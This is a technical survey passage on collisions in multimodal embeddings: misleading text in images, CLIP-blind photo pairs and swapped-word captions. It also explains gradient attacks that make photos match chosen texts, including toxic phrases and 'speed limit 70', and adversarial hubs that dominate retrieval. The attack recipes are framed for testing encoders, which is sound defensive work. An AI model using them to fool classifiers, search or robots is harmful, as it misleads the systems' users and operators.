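Other recent benchmarks test more than naming objects. RIO-Bench, which Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues introduced in *Read or Ignore?* (2025), includes questions about objects in pictures with misleading text. On the multiple-choice version, Liu and colleagues measured 70% accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, 53% for InternVL3.5-14B and 48% for Gemma 3 12B. The models' errors include ordinary mistakes as well as those the text caused. In *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026), Qi, Cui and colleagues overlay text that contradicts what a scene shows about time, actions, objects or positions. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests household robots with printed stickers placed in the physical scene.

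### Different photos with nearly the same embedding

Two photos can also collide when neither contains any writing. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for such pairs by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, the image model trained without text. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. The CLIP threshold has to be high because even unrelated photos have fairly high similarities in CLIP.

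The researchers then looked at the photos and wrote questions whose answers differ between the two members of a pair, such as which way a dog is facing. Their benchmark has 150 pairs, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both photos, so guessing between two options scores 25% on average. People scored 95.7%. Google's Gemini scored 40.7%, OpenAI's GPT-4V 38.7% and LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder, 24.7%.

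Shared representations are, unsurprisingly, weak at encoding direction. Captions seldom mention which way a dog faces, so contrastive training does little to reward preserving that information. Zhang and colleagues also found that mirroring an image barely changed its ImageBind embedding. This stability helps in a search for dogs but is a problem when reading arrows on road signs.

The scores do not estimate how often models fail on ordinary photos, because the researchers selected difficult pairs. The scores also cannot show that CLIP caused the errors of GPT-4V or Gemini, whose image encoders are not public. The method finds only differences that DINOv2 captures, so it misses details that neither encoder captures.

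Developers have since replaced all of those models, but a more recent test with a different design shows that newer models can still miss something that people see easily. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which two texts occupy the same space, one spelled in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. They showed the images to ten people and six closed models (two versions each of GPT-5.6, Gemini and Claude).

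At 512 × 512 pixels, people transcribed both texts perfectly in 96% of the images. The models read between 80% and 99.7% of the outlined texts but at most 1% of the shaded ones, even when the prompt explained how the image worked. When the researchers shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read 94% to 100% of the shaded texts.

The models can therefore read the shaded text, but not when sharp outlines compete with it. Two images with the same outlined text but different shaded texts would probably get the same transcription, which would make them a decision-relevant collision. İncidelen and colleagues did not test such pairs and could not tell at which stage the models lose the information. The models sometimes got a few shaded letters right and guessed the rest, so at least some of the information gets through. The study also used only one visual style.

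### Captions that reuse the same words

The caption "A baby is sitting on a bed and reaching for the laptop keys" contains exactly the same words as "A bed is sitting on a baby and reaching for the laptop keys". A text encoder that simply added up one vector per word would give the two captions identical embeddings:

$$e(t) = \sum_{w \in t} v_w$$

CLIP's text encoder uses word order, but not reliably. *Can LLMs Deceive CLIP?* (Ahn, Yun and colleagues, 2025) shows a photo of a baby on a bed for which CLIP scores a caption that puts the bed on the baby higher than the correct one. Contrastive training is a plausible cause. The wrong captions in a training batch usually describe entirely different pictures, so recognising words such as "baby" and "bed" is enough to find the right one. A caption with two nouns swapped would rarely be among them.

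Ahn and colleagues built a benchmark called MAC to find many kinds of such failures. A language model receives a correct caption $t$ for an input $x$, which can be an image, a video or a sound, and writes an altered caption $\tilde t$. The attempt succeeds only if it passes four tests:

- The embedding of $\tilde t$ is more similar to that of $x$ than the embedding of $t$ is.
- Models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another agree that $t$ does not imply $\tilde t$.
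- The number of word changes is below half the average caption length, or about five words for the photo captions.
- The caption follows the instructions and avoids banned shortcuts, such as adding "not".

Each test gives a 1 or a 0, and the success rate over $M$ inputs is

$$R = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i^c \, s_i^u \, s_i^d \, s_i^a$$

where the four factors are the results for caption $i$ in the order above. The product is 1 only if all four tests succeed. A second score is the entropy of the word changes, $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of all changes that are of type $j$. It falls when the language model keeps using one trick, such as inserting "vintage".

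The second test is weaker evidence of collisions than it appears, because it counts captions that do not contradict the picture. One successful caption, "A baby is sitting on a bed and accidentally typing an email", scored 0.37, against 0.34 for the original. The original caption does not imply the new one, but the photo shows a baby reaching for a laptop keyboard and does not rule it out, so CLIP's higher score may be reasonable. Counting only captions that contradict the picture would measure collisions more cleanly.

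$R$ also does not estimate how often ordinary captions cause errors, because the method searches for failures. The language model can write several candidates for each input, and a filter keeps the most deceptive. Ahn and colleagues also trained the language model further on its own successful captions. The search still needs only the target's embeddings, and its results are normal sentences. To get a simple error rate, a tester can swap two nouns in every suitable caption in a collection, discard the swaps that remain true, and count how often the false caption scores higher.

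### Features for images, text or both

If particular parts of a model caused these collisions, a tester could look for them directly. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, sorted CLIP's features by whether images or texts activate them more. *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, another version of this work, defines the score of feature $d$ over $M$ matched pairs as

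$$R(d) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|u_{i,d}|}{|u_{i,d}| + |v_{i,d}|}$$

where $u_i$ is the image embedding of pair $i$ and $v_i$ is its text embedding. A score near 1 means that images activate the feature far more strongly, and a score near 0 means that texts do. Features more than one standard deviation above the average count as image-dominant, those more than one below it as text-dominant, and the rest as shared.

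One image-dominant feature responds to repeated patterns of many shapes and colours. A shared feature responds to both photos and descriptions of people exercising. A text-dominant feature responds to sentences about affectionate couples, and the photos that activate it most show couples and people dressed in red. If an image search uses this feature, a photo of a person in a red coat may move closer to captions about romance.

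The sorting is less convincing. Both versions describe most features as shared, but the sorting rule almost guarantees this, because about 68% of values in a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the average. The versions also differ on whether CLIP's scores lean towards text or images. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, a test on one CLIP model uses 426 image-dominant features, 554 text-dominant features and only 44 shared ones.

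That test removed features from the embeddings and then trained a classifier on what was left. Removing the text-dominant features lowered accuracy on texts from 71.3% to 68.3%, but removing 554 random features lowered it to 69.3%. Removing the image-dominant features lowered accuracy on images by only 0.7 points more than removing random ones. A tester should not treat a feature's category as evidence that it is safe or dangerous.

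Liu and colleagues have stronger evidence about where CLIP reads text. They pasted words at known positions in ordinary photos and examined the attention heads in the last fifth of the image encoder's layers. For each head, they calculated how much its output depended on the average patch with text ($m_{\text{text}}$) and on the average patch without it ($m_{\text{other}}$). The head's score is

$$\frac{m_{\text{text}}}{m_{\text{text}} + m_{\text{other}}}$$

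so a head with no preference scores 0.5. In one model, ViT-H/14, they picked out 15 heads with unusually high scores for their layer and stopped them from passing information from the patches to the final embedding. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 photos with misleading words, object accuracy rose from 53% to 76%, and the share of photos labelled with the written word fell from 42% to about 15%. Accuracy on clean photos was still about 83%. Much of the error in this model therefore depends on a small number of components that ordinary object recognition hardly needs.

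In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied a later stage, the language model inside PaliGemma 2, a Google model that answers questions about images. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, with only a few active at once. They identified features linked to reading text, judging spatial relations and recognising unsafe content. To test how much these features depend on the image, they replaced it with plain grey and kept the question the same.

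The text-reading features lost 36.8% of their average activation, compared with 21.8% for the safety features and 8.3% for the spatial ones. The text-reading features also lost the most when the researchers substituted random noise or another picture from the same set. Although they depended most on the image, they kept nearly two thirds of their activation when there was no text to read. An active text-reading feature is therefore weak evidence that the picture contains writing, because the wording of the question can also activate it. These figures describe a language model that has already received the image, so they do not show how CLIP's embedding behaves.

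### When a shared feature is useful

A feature that responds to both an object and its written name helps when either is a good answer. Someone searching holiday photos for "pharmacy" probably wants the shopfront with that word on it, even if nothing else in the picture identifies the shop. The same feature can make a system that counts stock from photos record apples as oranges if their crate has an old "oranges" label. The embedding may be identical in both uses, so a tester has to decide what counts as an error based on the system's purpose.

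RIO-Bench tests this distinction by combining two tasks, identifying an object and reading text, with clean and misleading images. A model that ignores all writing does well on the first task but fails the second. According to *Read or Ignore?*, earlier defences tend to have this problem because they make models less sensitive to text, while strong models without them tend to rely on text too much. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an image encoder that can be instructed to embed or ignore the writing in a picture, which made it more robust to stickers naming a wrong ImageNet class. This helps only if the user knows in advance whether the task requires reading the text.

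### Searching a collection for collisions

A tester can adapt the search for CLIP-blind pairs to other collections by embedding every item with the system's own encoder and ranking the pairs by similarity. A million photos form about 500 billion pairs, so retrieving only the nearest few neighbours of each item is more practical. Pairs of photos need a separate ranking from photo-text pairs because of the modality gap.

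A second model then checks the closest pairs. For photos, DINOv2 is a better choice than another version of CLIP, which may have the same errors. For captions, the second model can be one that judges whether each sentence implies the other. If a photo contains writing, the tester can paint over it and embed the photo again. A large change in the decision margin means the writing influenced the label. Embedding a much smaller copy of each image may also reveal content that sharp lines had masked.

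Some of the second model's disagreements will be false alarms, since DINOv2 did worse than CLIP at retrieving dogs and cats in Herzog and Wang's test. People should therefore label the disputed pairs, ideally two people per pair, without seeing either model's score. The question they answer should reflect the system's purpose, so "Do these products need different safety warnings?" is more useful than "Are these photos similar?" The tester then runs the confirmed pairs through the whole system to see which ones change its output.

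Suppose the two models disagree on 10,000 close pairs, and people examine a random 400 of these and confirm 100 collisions. The estimate for all 10,000 is 2,500, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2,100 to 2,900. This estimate leaves out collisions that both models missed, so people also need to label some of the close pairs on which the models agreed. If there are 90,000 of those and a random sample of 200 contains two collisions, the estimate for this group is another 900, with an interval of about 100 to 3,200. Most of the uncertainty comes from this group, so further labelling should start there.

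## Making an image collide with a chosen text

An attacker who has an image encoder's weights can choose any photo and any sentence, then alter the photo until its embedding is close to the sentence's. Zhang et al. and Salman et al. each published a method for this. Both methods repeatedly change the photo's pixels in the direction that brings its embedding closer to the text's. They differ mainly in how they keep the changes small.

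### Two ways to move a photo towards a text

Zhang and colleagues look for a change $\delta$ to the photo $x$ that makes this loss as small as possible:

$$L_{\cos}(\delta) = 1 - \cos\left(\theta^{(\text{image})}(x+\delta),\, \theta^{(\text{text})}(y)\right)$$

Here $y$ is the chosen text, and no entry of $\delta$ may exceed the perturbation limit $\epsilon$. They use projected gradient descent, a standard method for problems with such a limit, and run it for 7,500 steps. The text never changes, so the attacker embeds it only once. Each step then has four parts:

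1. Embed the current version of the photo and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Training a network relies on the same kind of calculation, but there the weights change and the pixels stay fixed.
3. Move each pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Return any value that has moved too far to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.

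With a limit of 4/255, for example, the projection puts a colour value that started at 120 and has reached 125 back to 124.

Salman and colleagues instead minimise half the squared distance between the two embeddings:

$$L_{\text{dist}}(\Delta x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|f_I(x_0+\Delta x) - f_T(t)\right\|^2$$

The original photo is $x_0$, the chosen text is $t$, and $f_I$ and $f_T$ are the image and text encoders. The gradient is approximately

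$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{dist}}}{\partial x} \approx J^{\top}\left(f_I(x_0+\Delta x) - f_T(t)\right)$$

For ImageBind, the bracket contains 1,024 numbers, one for each entry of the embedding. Each number is the remaining difference between that entry and its target. The matrix $J$ contains how strongly each entry responds to each pixel value. Multiplying the differences by the transpose of $J$ gives a change for every pixel, and the changes are largest for the pixels that most influence the entries furthest from their targets.

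This procedure has no projection to keep the changes small, but in practice they stay small because small steps from the original photo reach a match before the picture visibly changes. The search took around 40,000 steps with a step size of 0.001 and around 8,000 with a step size of 0.09. The loss sometimes jumped up during the search, but the final pictures looked the same at either step size.

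| | Cosine procedure | Squared-distance procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each pixel value | 1/255 to 32/255, fixed in advance | none |
| Number of steps | 7,500 | about 8,000 to 40,000 |
| What the results measure | closeness reached within a given limit | size of the change that a match required |

The two losses look different but have nearly the same effect. For any embeddings $u$ and $v$,

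$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|u-v\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2\right) - \|u\|\,\|v\|\cos(u,v)$$

If both embeddings have length 1, the right-hand side is $1-\cos(u,v)$, the loss in the cosine procedure. If their lengths are fixed at other values, reducing the distance still raises the cosine. The choice of loss matters only when the length of the image embedding can vary, because minimizing the squared distance also moves that length towards the text embedding's length. Zhang and colleagues chose the cosine because ImageBind scales the embeddings of some modalities differently.

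### Why invisible changes are enough

On ImageBind, changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 raised the average similarity between a photo and an unrelated label from 0.09 to 0.57. A change of 1/255 is the smallest an ordinary image file can store, and it is too small to see.

Let $s(x)$ be the similarity between photo $x$ and the target text, and let $g_i$ be the rate at which $s$ changes with pixel value $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a small change $\delta$,

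$$s(x+\delta) \approx s(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker gains most by moving every value by the full limit, upwards where $g_i$ is positive and downwards where it is negative. The gain is then $\epsilon \sum |g_i|$, or $n\,\epsilon\,\bar g$, where $\bar g$ is the average size of the $g_i$. ImageBind takes $n = 150{,}528$ pixel values, so a limit of 1/255 gives $n\epsilon \approx 590$. The average sensitivity needed for the observed gain is

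$$\bar g = \frac{0.57 - 0.09}{590} \approx 0.0008$$

At that sensitivity, changing a single colour value from 0 to 255 would change the similarity by only 0.0008, but the attacker adjusts all 150,528 values so that their effects add up.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the similarity. If each value moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the similarity typically changes by about $\epsilon\,\bar g\sqrt{n}$, or 0.001, assuming the $g_i$ are all of similar size. The targeted change is nearly 400 times as effective, so an encoder can pass every test with random noise and still be vulnerable to targeted changes.

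The calculation works backwards from a measured result, so it explains that result but does not predict it. It also treats the encoder as linear, which is reasonable only for small changes. At a limit of 4/255, the same sensitivity would imply a gain of 1.9, but a photo that starts at a similarity of 0.09 can gain at most 0.91, because similarity cannot exceed 1. The measured gain was 0.78.

### Results for photos

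Zhang and colleagues took 100 random ImageNet photos and paired each with the label of another photo chosen at random, written as "A photo of a …". They then ran the cosine procedure at five limits. The table gives the share of photos that received the target label and, in brackets, the average similarity to that label. The thermal images had only two possible labels, "Person" and "Street", and the target was always the wrong one.

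| Limit | ImageBind, photos | AudioCLIP, photos | ImageBind, thermal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% (0.09) | 1% (0.07) | 32% (0.05) |
| 1/255 | 93% (0.57) | 90% (0.36) | 39% (0.07) |
| 4/255 | 100% (0.87) | 100% (0.65) | 87% (0.17) |
| 8/255 | 100% (0.92) | 100% (0.73) | 100% (0.28) |
| 16/255 | 100% (0.96) | 100% (0.78) | 100% (0.42) |
| 32/255 | 100% (0.97) | 100% (0.81) | 100% (0.56) |

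With 100 photos, a rate of 93% has a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%, and a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of 97%. This sampling error is too small to affect the conclusion that both classifiers gave altered photos the attacker's chosen label more reliably than they gave unaltered photos the correct one. ImageBind labeled 67% of the unaltered photos correctly, and AudioCLIP only 27%.

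At 1/255, the altered photos were about twice as similar to their target as real photos are to their correct labels. On ImageBind, an unrelated photo and label are about 85° apart, and a matching pair is about 73° apart. The attack reduced the angle between the photo and its target to 55° at 1/255 and to about 16° at 16/255. These easily qualify as near collisions, but they are not exact because every average similarity is below 1.

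The extra closeness matters because it makes the result less dependent on the list of labels. Suppose a photo has similarity $s$ to its target text. A rival label cannot win if its own similarity to the target text is below

$$2s^2 - 1$$

This follows from the angles. If the photo is 16° from the target and the rival text is more than 32° from the target, the rival must be more than 16° from the photo. For $s = 0.96$ the threshold is 0.84, so the photo keeps its false label unless another label on the list has nearly the same embedding as the target. For $s = 0.57$ the threshold is negative and guarantees very little, although the target still won 93% of the time against the labels in the experiment.

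Most of the increase in similarity happens early. In a separate experiment at 16/255, Zhang and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, and the average similarity on ImageBind had already reached 0.77. The classifier chose the target label for every photo.

The changes to the photos exploit ImageBind in particular and do not make a photo of a dog look more like a car in general. An image classifier trained separately from ImageBind gave 77% of the altered photos their original label, compared with 85% before the change, and gave none of them the target label.

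In the image-generation test described earlier, the target was the top label for 64% of the generated pictures and among the top five for 92%. The original label was never the top one and was among the top five for only 1%. Zhang and colleagues say they kept only photos for which the generator worked properly before the attack, but it is unclear how to reconcile this with the 42% success rate they report for unaltered photos.

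### Sound and thermal images

The cosine procedure needs only an input made of continuous numbers, so it also works on sound. ImageBind receives each recording as a spectrogram, a grid of loudness values by pitch and time, which the attacker can treat like a picture, while AudioCLIP receives the sound wave itself. A limit of 0.01 means something different on each model, so their results are not directly comparable.

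On ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues got the target label for 13% of sound clips at a limit of 0.005, 67% at 0.01 and all of them at 0.05. At 0.05, the average similarity was 0.78 between sounds and their target labels, compared with 0.11 between sounds and their true labels. They also tested retrieving a chosen caption from a sound, which worked for 48% of clips at 0.01 and 99% at 0.05. ImageBind was never trained on pairs of sounds and texts, so the attack does not depend on training with such pairs.

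AudioCLIP was easier to attack at its smallest limit, 0.005, where 93% of classification attacks succeeded. But its similarity levelled off at around 0.41, even when the limit was 100 times larger. An evaluator who looked for similarities near 1 would miss these collisions, although nearly all of them were misclassified.

Thermal images were more resistant. At 1/255, only 39% received the wrong label, and 32% of them had it before any change. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because thermal images start out less similar to their target labels and have one channel where colour photos have three, which leaves fewer values to alter. The number of channels can explain only a small part of the difference. At 1/255, the average similarity rose by 0.48 for photos but by less than 0.02 for thermal images, a ratio of over 30 to 1, while having a third as many values should reduce the gain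 by a factor of about three. The thermal encoder must also be less sensitive to each value, at least near the original images. That protection disappears at 8/255, where every thermal image received the wrong label.

### Matching photos to 992 toxic phrases

Salman and colleagues tested the squared-distance procedure on ImageBind with toxic comments as the chosen texts. They used three lists, with 68 one-token comments, 332 two-token comments and 592 three-token comments. They altered ImageNet photos to match the comments and report a 100% success rate on each list. They also matched photos from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and comments from a larger set of toxic texts.

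The procedure can make one photo match many texts or many photos match the same text. In one example, three versions of a strawberry photo look identical but match three different texts. In another, the researchers altered web photos of a stop sign, a road junction, a bridge, a building and a tunnel until ImageBind labelled each one "speed limit 70". Photos that match the same text also collide with each other. By the same argument about angles, two photos that each have a similarity of 0.96 to a text have a similarity of at least 0.84 to each other.

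With no limit on the changes, their size is a result of the experiment. The paper measures it in several ways:

| Length of phrase | Success rate | Total change | Largest change to one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 100% | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 2 tokens | 100% | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| 3 tokens | 100% | 0.47 | 0.03 |

The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, averaged over the photos. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a total of 0.98 means a typical value changed by about 0.6/255. The paper also measures picture quality, and reports average peak signal-to-noise ratios of 43 to 47 decibels, which correspond to a somewhat larger typical change of between 1/255 and 2/255. The decibel figures are a safer guide because they don't depend on the scale of the pixel values. By either measure, the average change is far too small to notice.

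The largest changes would exceed the 16/255 limit that researchers often use, since 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 23/255. Such changes are rare. Salman and colleagues count only 25 pixels with a change above 0.1. A fixed limit of 16/255 would rule out some of these pictures but allow others in which every pixel changes by 16/255. Neither kind of measurement fully captures what a person would notice.

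The success rate measures only how often ImageBind matches an altered photo to the intended phrase. The researchers used ImageBind both to guide the search and to classify the result, so a score of 100% shows that the search works on ImageBind. It does not show whether another encoder would make the same error, or whether a caption generator would write anything toxic when given the altered embedding. If the labels are all toxic phrases, the classifier also cannot choose a harmless label such as "strawberry".

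Another result partly settles that last doubt. Every altered photo was more similar to its target phrase than any two different phrases in the lists were to each other. The photos were therefore close enough to their targets that an unrelated label such as "strawberry" would be unlikely to match them better.

### Matching a phrase or a concept

An attacker rarely knows the exact wording a system will use. The experiments above measured success against the same text that guided the search, which is the easiest case. Zhifang Zhang, Jiahan Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*, repeated the cosine procedure with a limit of 8/255 and 100 steps, then tested it on different wordings of the same idea. For example, a photo altered to match "A photo of an elephant" also had to match "A walking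 elephant".

The researchers tested three encoders: ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE. In classification the collisions mostly survived, with success rates of 77% to 95% on ImageNet labels and 97% or more on a second dataset. In text-to-image search on MS-COCO, the altered photo was the top result for only 10% to 29% of the new queries. Their explanation is that labels for a class all resemble each other, whereas captions that mention an elephant can describe many different scenes. Search is also harder because the altered photo has to rank above real photos of elephants, while in classification it only needs to be closer to the target than to the other labels.

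An attacker can largely overcome this by aiming at many wordings at once. For target texts $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the loss becomes

$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \cos\left(\theta^{(\text{image})}(x+\delta),\, \theta^{(\text{text})}(y_j)\right)$$

Including many captions in the loss pulls the photo towards their average direction. With 50 captions, the success rate in MS-COCO search rose from 20% to 71% on ImageBind and from 29% to 87% on LanguageBind. One-PEACE was harder to attack, and its rate rose from 10% to 31%. The attacker does not need the exact query, only a collection of captions that contain the relevant keyword. Choosing a single caption more carefully helps much less. In a smaller test on ImageBind, a random caption gave a success rate of 14%, the most central of 5,000 captions gave 18%, and the average over many captions gave 49%.

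Zhifang Zhang and colleagues also compared the procedure with two methods that first turn the target text into a picture and then match the photo to that picture. Those methods averaged only 35% to 37% in classification and never produced the top result in a search. The modality gap is a plausible explanation, because even a perfect copy of an elephant photo's embedding would be no closer to the word "elephant" than ordinary elephant photos are, a similarity of about 0.29 on ImageBind. Aiming directly at the text brings the altered photo much closer to it than any real photo gets, but also leaves the embedding far from those of ordinary photos, which could reveal the attack.

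The reverse attack, altering a text to match a chosen picture, is much harder. With up to 10% of a text's tokens changed, attacks using the cosine objective succeeded in 26% of classification trials and 11% of searches. Each position in a text allows only a limited number of words, so the attacker cannot combine thousands of tiny changes as with pixels.

Attacks on audio classification succeeded 100% of the time, so audio was as easy to attack as images. But when a search used different wording from the attacker's target text, matching the audio to one text worked less than 1% of the time. Averaging over many texts raised this to 65%. The earlier experiment reached 99% in audio retrieval, but it used a larger perturbation limit, a different dataset, and the exact caption that the attacker had targeted. Testing with only that caption will overestimate how well the attack works on a search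 engine.

### A flaw of the representation or an ordinary adversarial example

Salman and colleagues describe their method as "fundamentally different" from an adversarial attack. They argue that a traditional attack changes the output of one particular classifier. Their procedure uses no classifier during the search, so every system that uses the embedding should treat the altered photo like the target. They trace the problem to the encoder, because nothing in a transformer prevents inputs with unrelated meanings from having similar embeddings. They suggest adding components to the embedding that are sensitive to such mismatches.

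This is arguably an ordinary adversarial example aimed at an earlier layer. The attacker still computes a gradient and changes pixels to reduce a loss, and only the loss differs, because it is based on the embedding rather than the final label. Zhang and colleagues describe their technique as standard. Attacking embeddings is also older than either paper. Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, did so because image-text search has no class labels to attack. Their procedure pushes a photo's embedding away from its original position but not towards any chosen text. With a limit of 2/255 and ten steps, it succeeded in 59% of trials against the top search result of ALBEF, an image-text model. Shafahi and colleagues' 2018 work on poisoning had already minimised a squared distance between features, although both inputs were photos.

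Classifiers that handle only images also have adversarial examples, so these don't depend on a shared representation. But a shared representation gives an attacker many more targets to choose from. An attacker facing a classifier with 1,000 fixed classes can only choose among those classes, while an attacker facing ImageBind can target any sentence, including one that no photo could illustrate.

But the practical concern remains that an error in the embedding can persist after a classifier is retrained and can affect several products at once.

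However, the claim that every later system will treat the image as the target is too strong, because only exact collisions guarantee this and both procedures produce near ones. The image generator often failed to turn these near collisions into the target. Salman and colleagues did not test the claim, since they measured success only with ImageBind's classifier.

### Newer encoders

Most of this evidence comes from old models. CLIP dates from 2021, AudioCLIP from 2022 and ImageBind from 2023. Salman and colleagues also name CLIPSeg, AltCLIP and BLIP-2, which date from 2022 and 2023, among the models they evaluated. The 2025 repetition by Zhifang Zhang and colleagues extended the tests to LanguageBind and One-PEACE, both from 2023.

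Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) attacked encoders including UniBind, from 2024, in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, UniBind's accuracy fell by 95% on ImageNet photos, 89% on sound clips and 51% on videos. The attacks only had to produce some wrong label, which is easier than producing a chosen one. The results therefore show that a small change can move UniBind's embeddings enough to cause errors, but not that an attacker can move them to a chosen position.

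The most recent example, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks complete vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Its method computes gradients only through the image encoder and ignores the much larger language model behind it. The paper reports that this takes less computation and still works on several open models. In its main example, a model mistakes a military tank for an ambulance.

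The success rates for ImageBind do not apply to an encoder released in 2025 or 2026. The reasoning about small changes probably does, because newer encoders still take in many thousands of pixel values, and a modest sensitivity to each is enough for small changes to add up. Training can lower that sensitivity, so the size of the risk has to be measured for each encoder.

If the encoder's weights are available, the measurement takes little computing time. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues recorded 121 milliseconds per pass on ImageBind with an NVIDIA V100, an older data-centre processor. If one pass is one step, 200 steps take about 24 seconds and 7,500 take about 15 minutes. A tester can alter a few hundred of the system's own photos at limits of 1/255 and 4/255, with randomly chosen targets. The tester should save each altered photo as an ordinary image file and embed the reloaded copy, because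 rounding to whole colour levels can erase part of such small changes. The tester then checks the result against several wordings of the target and records the decision margin as well as the label. A high success rate is conclusive evidence that the encoder is vulnerable, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it is robust, because a badly chosen step size can also make the attack fail.

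## One input that collides with many

A hub is an input whose embedding is close to those of many unrelated inputs, so it can turn up in thousands of unrelated searches. By contrast, a photo altered to match one sentence disrupts only searches for that sentence or something similar. Some ordinary photos are mild hubs, and an attacker can build much stronger ones.

### Why some items turn up everywhere

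In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) define $N_k(x)$ as the number of other points in a collection that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. Each point has $k$ nearest neighbours, so the average of $N_k$ is $k$, but $N_k$ may be far larger than $k$ for a few points.

The researchers drew 10,000 random points with every coordinate between 0 and 1 and calculated the skewness of $N_k$ for $k = 5$. Skewness is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and grows when a few values lie far above the rest. With straight-line distance, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.5 in 20 and 5.4 in 100. Coordinates drawn from a bell curve gave 19.2 in 100 dimensions. Across 50 real datasets, skewness also tended to increase with the number of dimensions (a rank correlation of 0.62).

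Hubs arise because some points lie nearer the centre of the data than others. If $y$ is a random point and $\mu$ is the centre, the average squared distance from a fixed point $x$ to $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-y\|^2 = \|x-\mu\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|y-\mu\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every $x$, so a point near the centre is closer to the other points on average. In three dimensions this hardly matters, because most of the 10,000 points have several others right beside them. In 100 dimensions they have no such close neighbours and all the distances are nearly equal, so being slightly closer on average is enough to put a central point on many lists.

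The one exception in Radovanović and colleagues' experiment was that points drawn from a bell curve produced no hubs under cosine distance. Cosine distance ignores length, and these points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so no direction is more central than another. The embeddings of trained encoders do have a centre, because neural networks pack them into a narrow region, according to Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*.

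*NeighborRetr* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for natural hubs in CLIP by counting how often each image in a test collection appeared in the top 15 results for text queries. Many images almost never appeared, while a few appeared very often, mostly for queries they did not match. When Sato and colleagues closed the modality gap, they found that labels can become hubs too.

### The average as the best hub

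Suppose an attacker wants one embedding $v$ that is as similar as possible to $n$ queries with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$. If all these vectors have length 1, the average similarity is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v\cdot e_i = v\cdot c, \qquad c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $v \cdot c$ is at most $\|c\|$, with equality only when $v$ points in the same direction as $c$. The best hub is therefore the average of the normalised query embeddings, as *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026) also shows.

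Take four invented queries:

| Query | Embedding | Similarity to query 1 | Similarity to the hub (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Their average is (0.8, 0, 0), which points in the direction (1, 0, 0). A hub in that direction has a similarity of 0.80 to every query, whereas a copy of query 1 would average 0.64. If the correct image for each query has a similarity of 0.70, the hub ranks first for all four.

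The length of $c$ shows how good a hub can get, because

$$\|c\|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_i\cdot e_j$$

The right-hand side is the average similarity between queries, counting each query's similarity to itself. In the example it is 0.64, whose square root is 0.80. A single hub can get closer to all the queries when they are more alike. But the argument is about average similarity, and the embedding with the highest average does not necessarily rank first for the most queries.

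### An image that outranks thousands of correct results

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used this average as a target in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. Their main test used 25,000 captions to search an index of 5,000 MS-COCO photos. They embedded 100 random captions with ImageBind and averaged the embeddings. They then altered a randomly chosen photo by projected gradient descent, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, until its embedding was close to that average, and added the altered photo to the index.

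The adversarial hub was the top result for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions. The strongest natural hub came first for 102, and the average photo in such an index comes first for five. The correct photo ranked first for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% afterwards. It was still in the top five almost as often (69.6%, down from 72.7%), because a single hub takes up only one place in the results.

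This works because the hub is closer to a typical caption than the photo the caption describes is. The average similarity between the hub and all the captions is 0.392, compared with 0.311 between photos and their own captions. A perfect copy of the captions' average would reach 0.454, so the altered photo achieved about 86% of the maximum possible average similarity.

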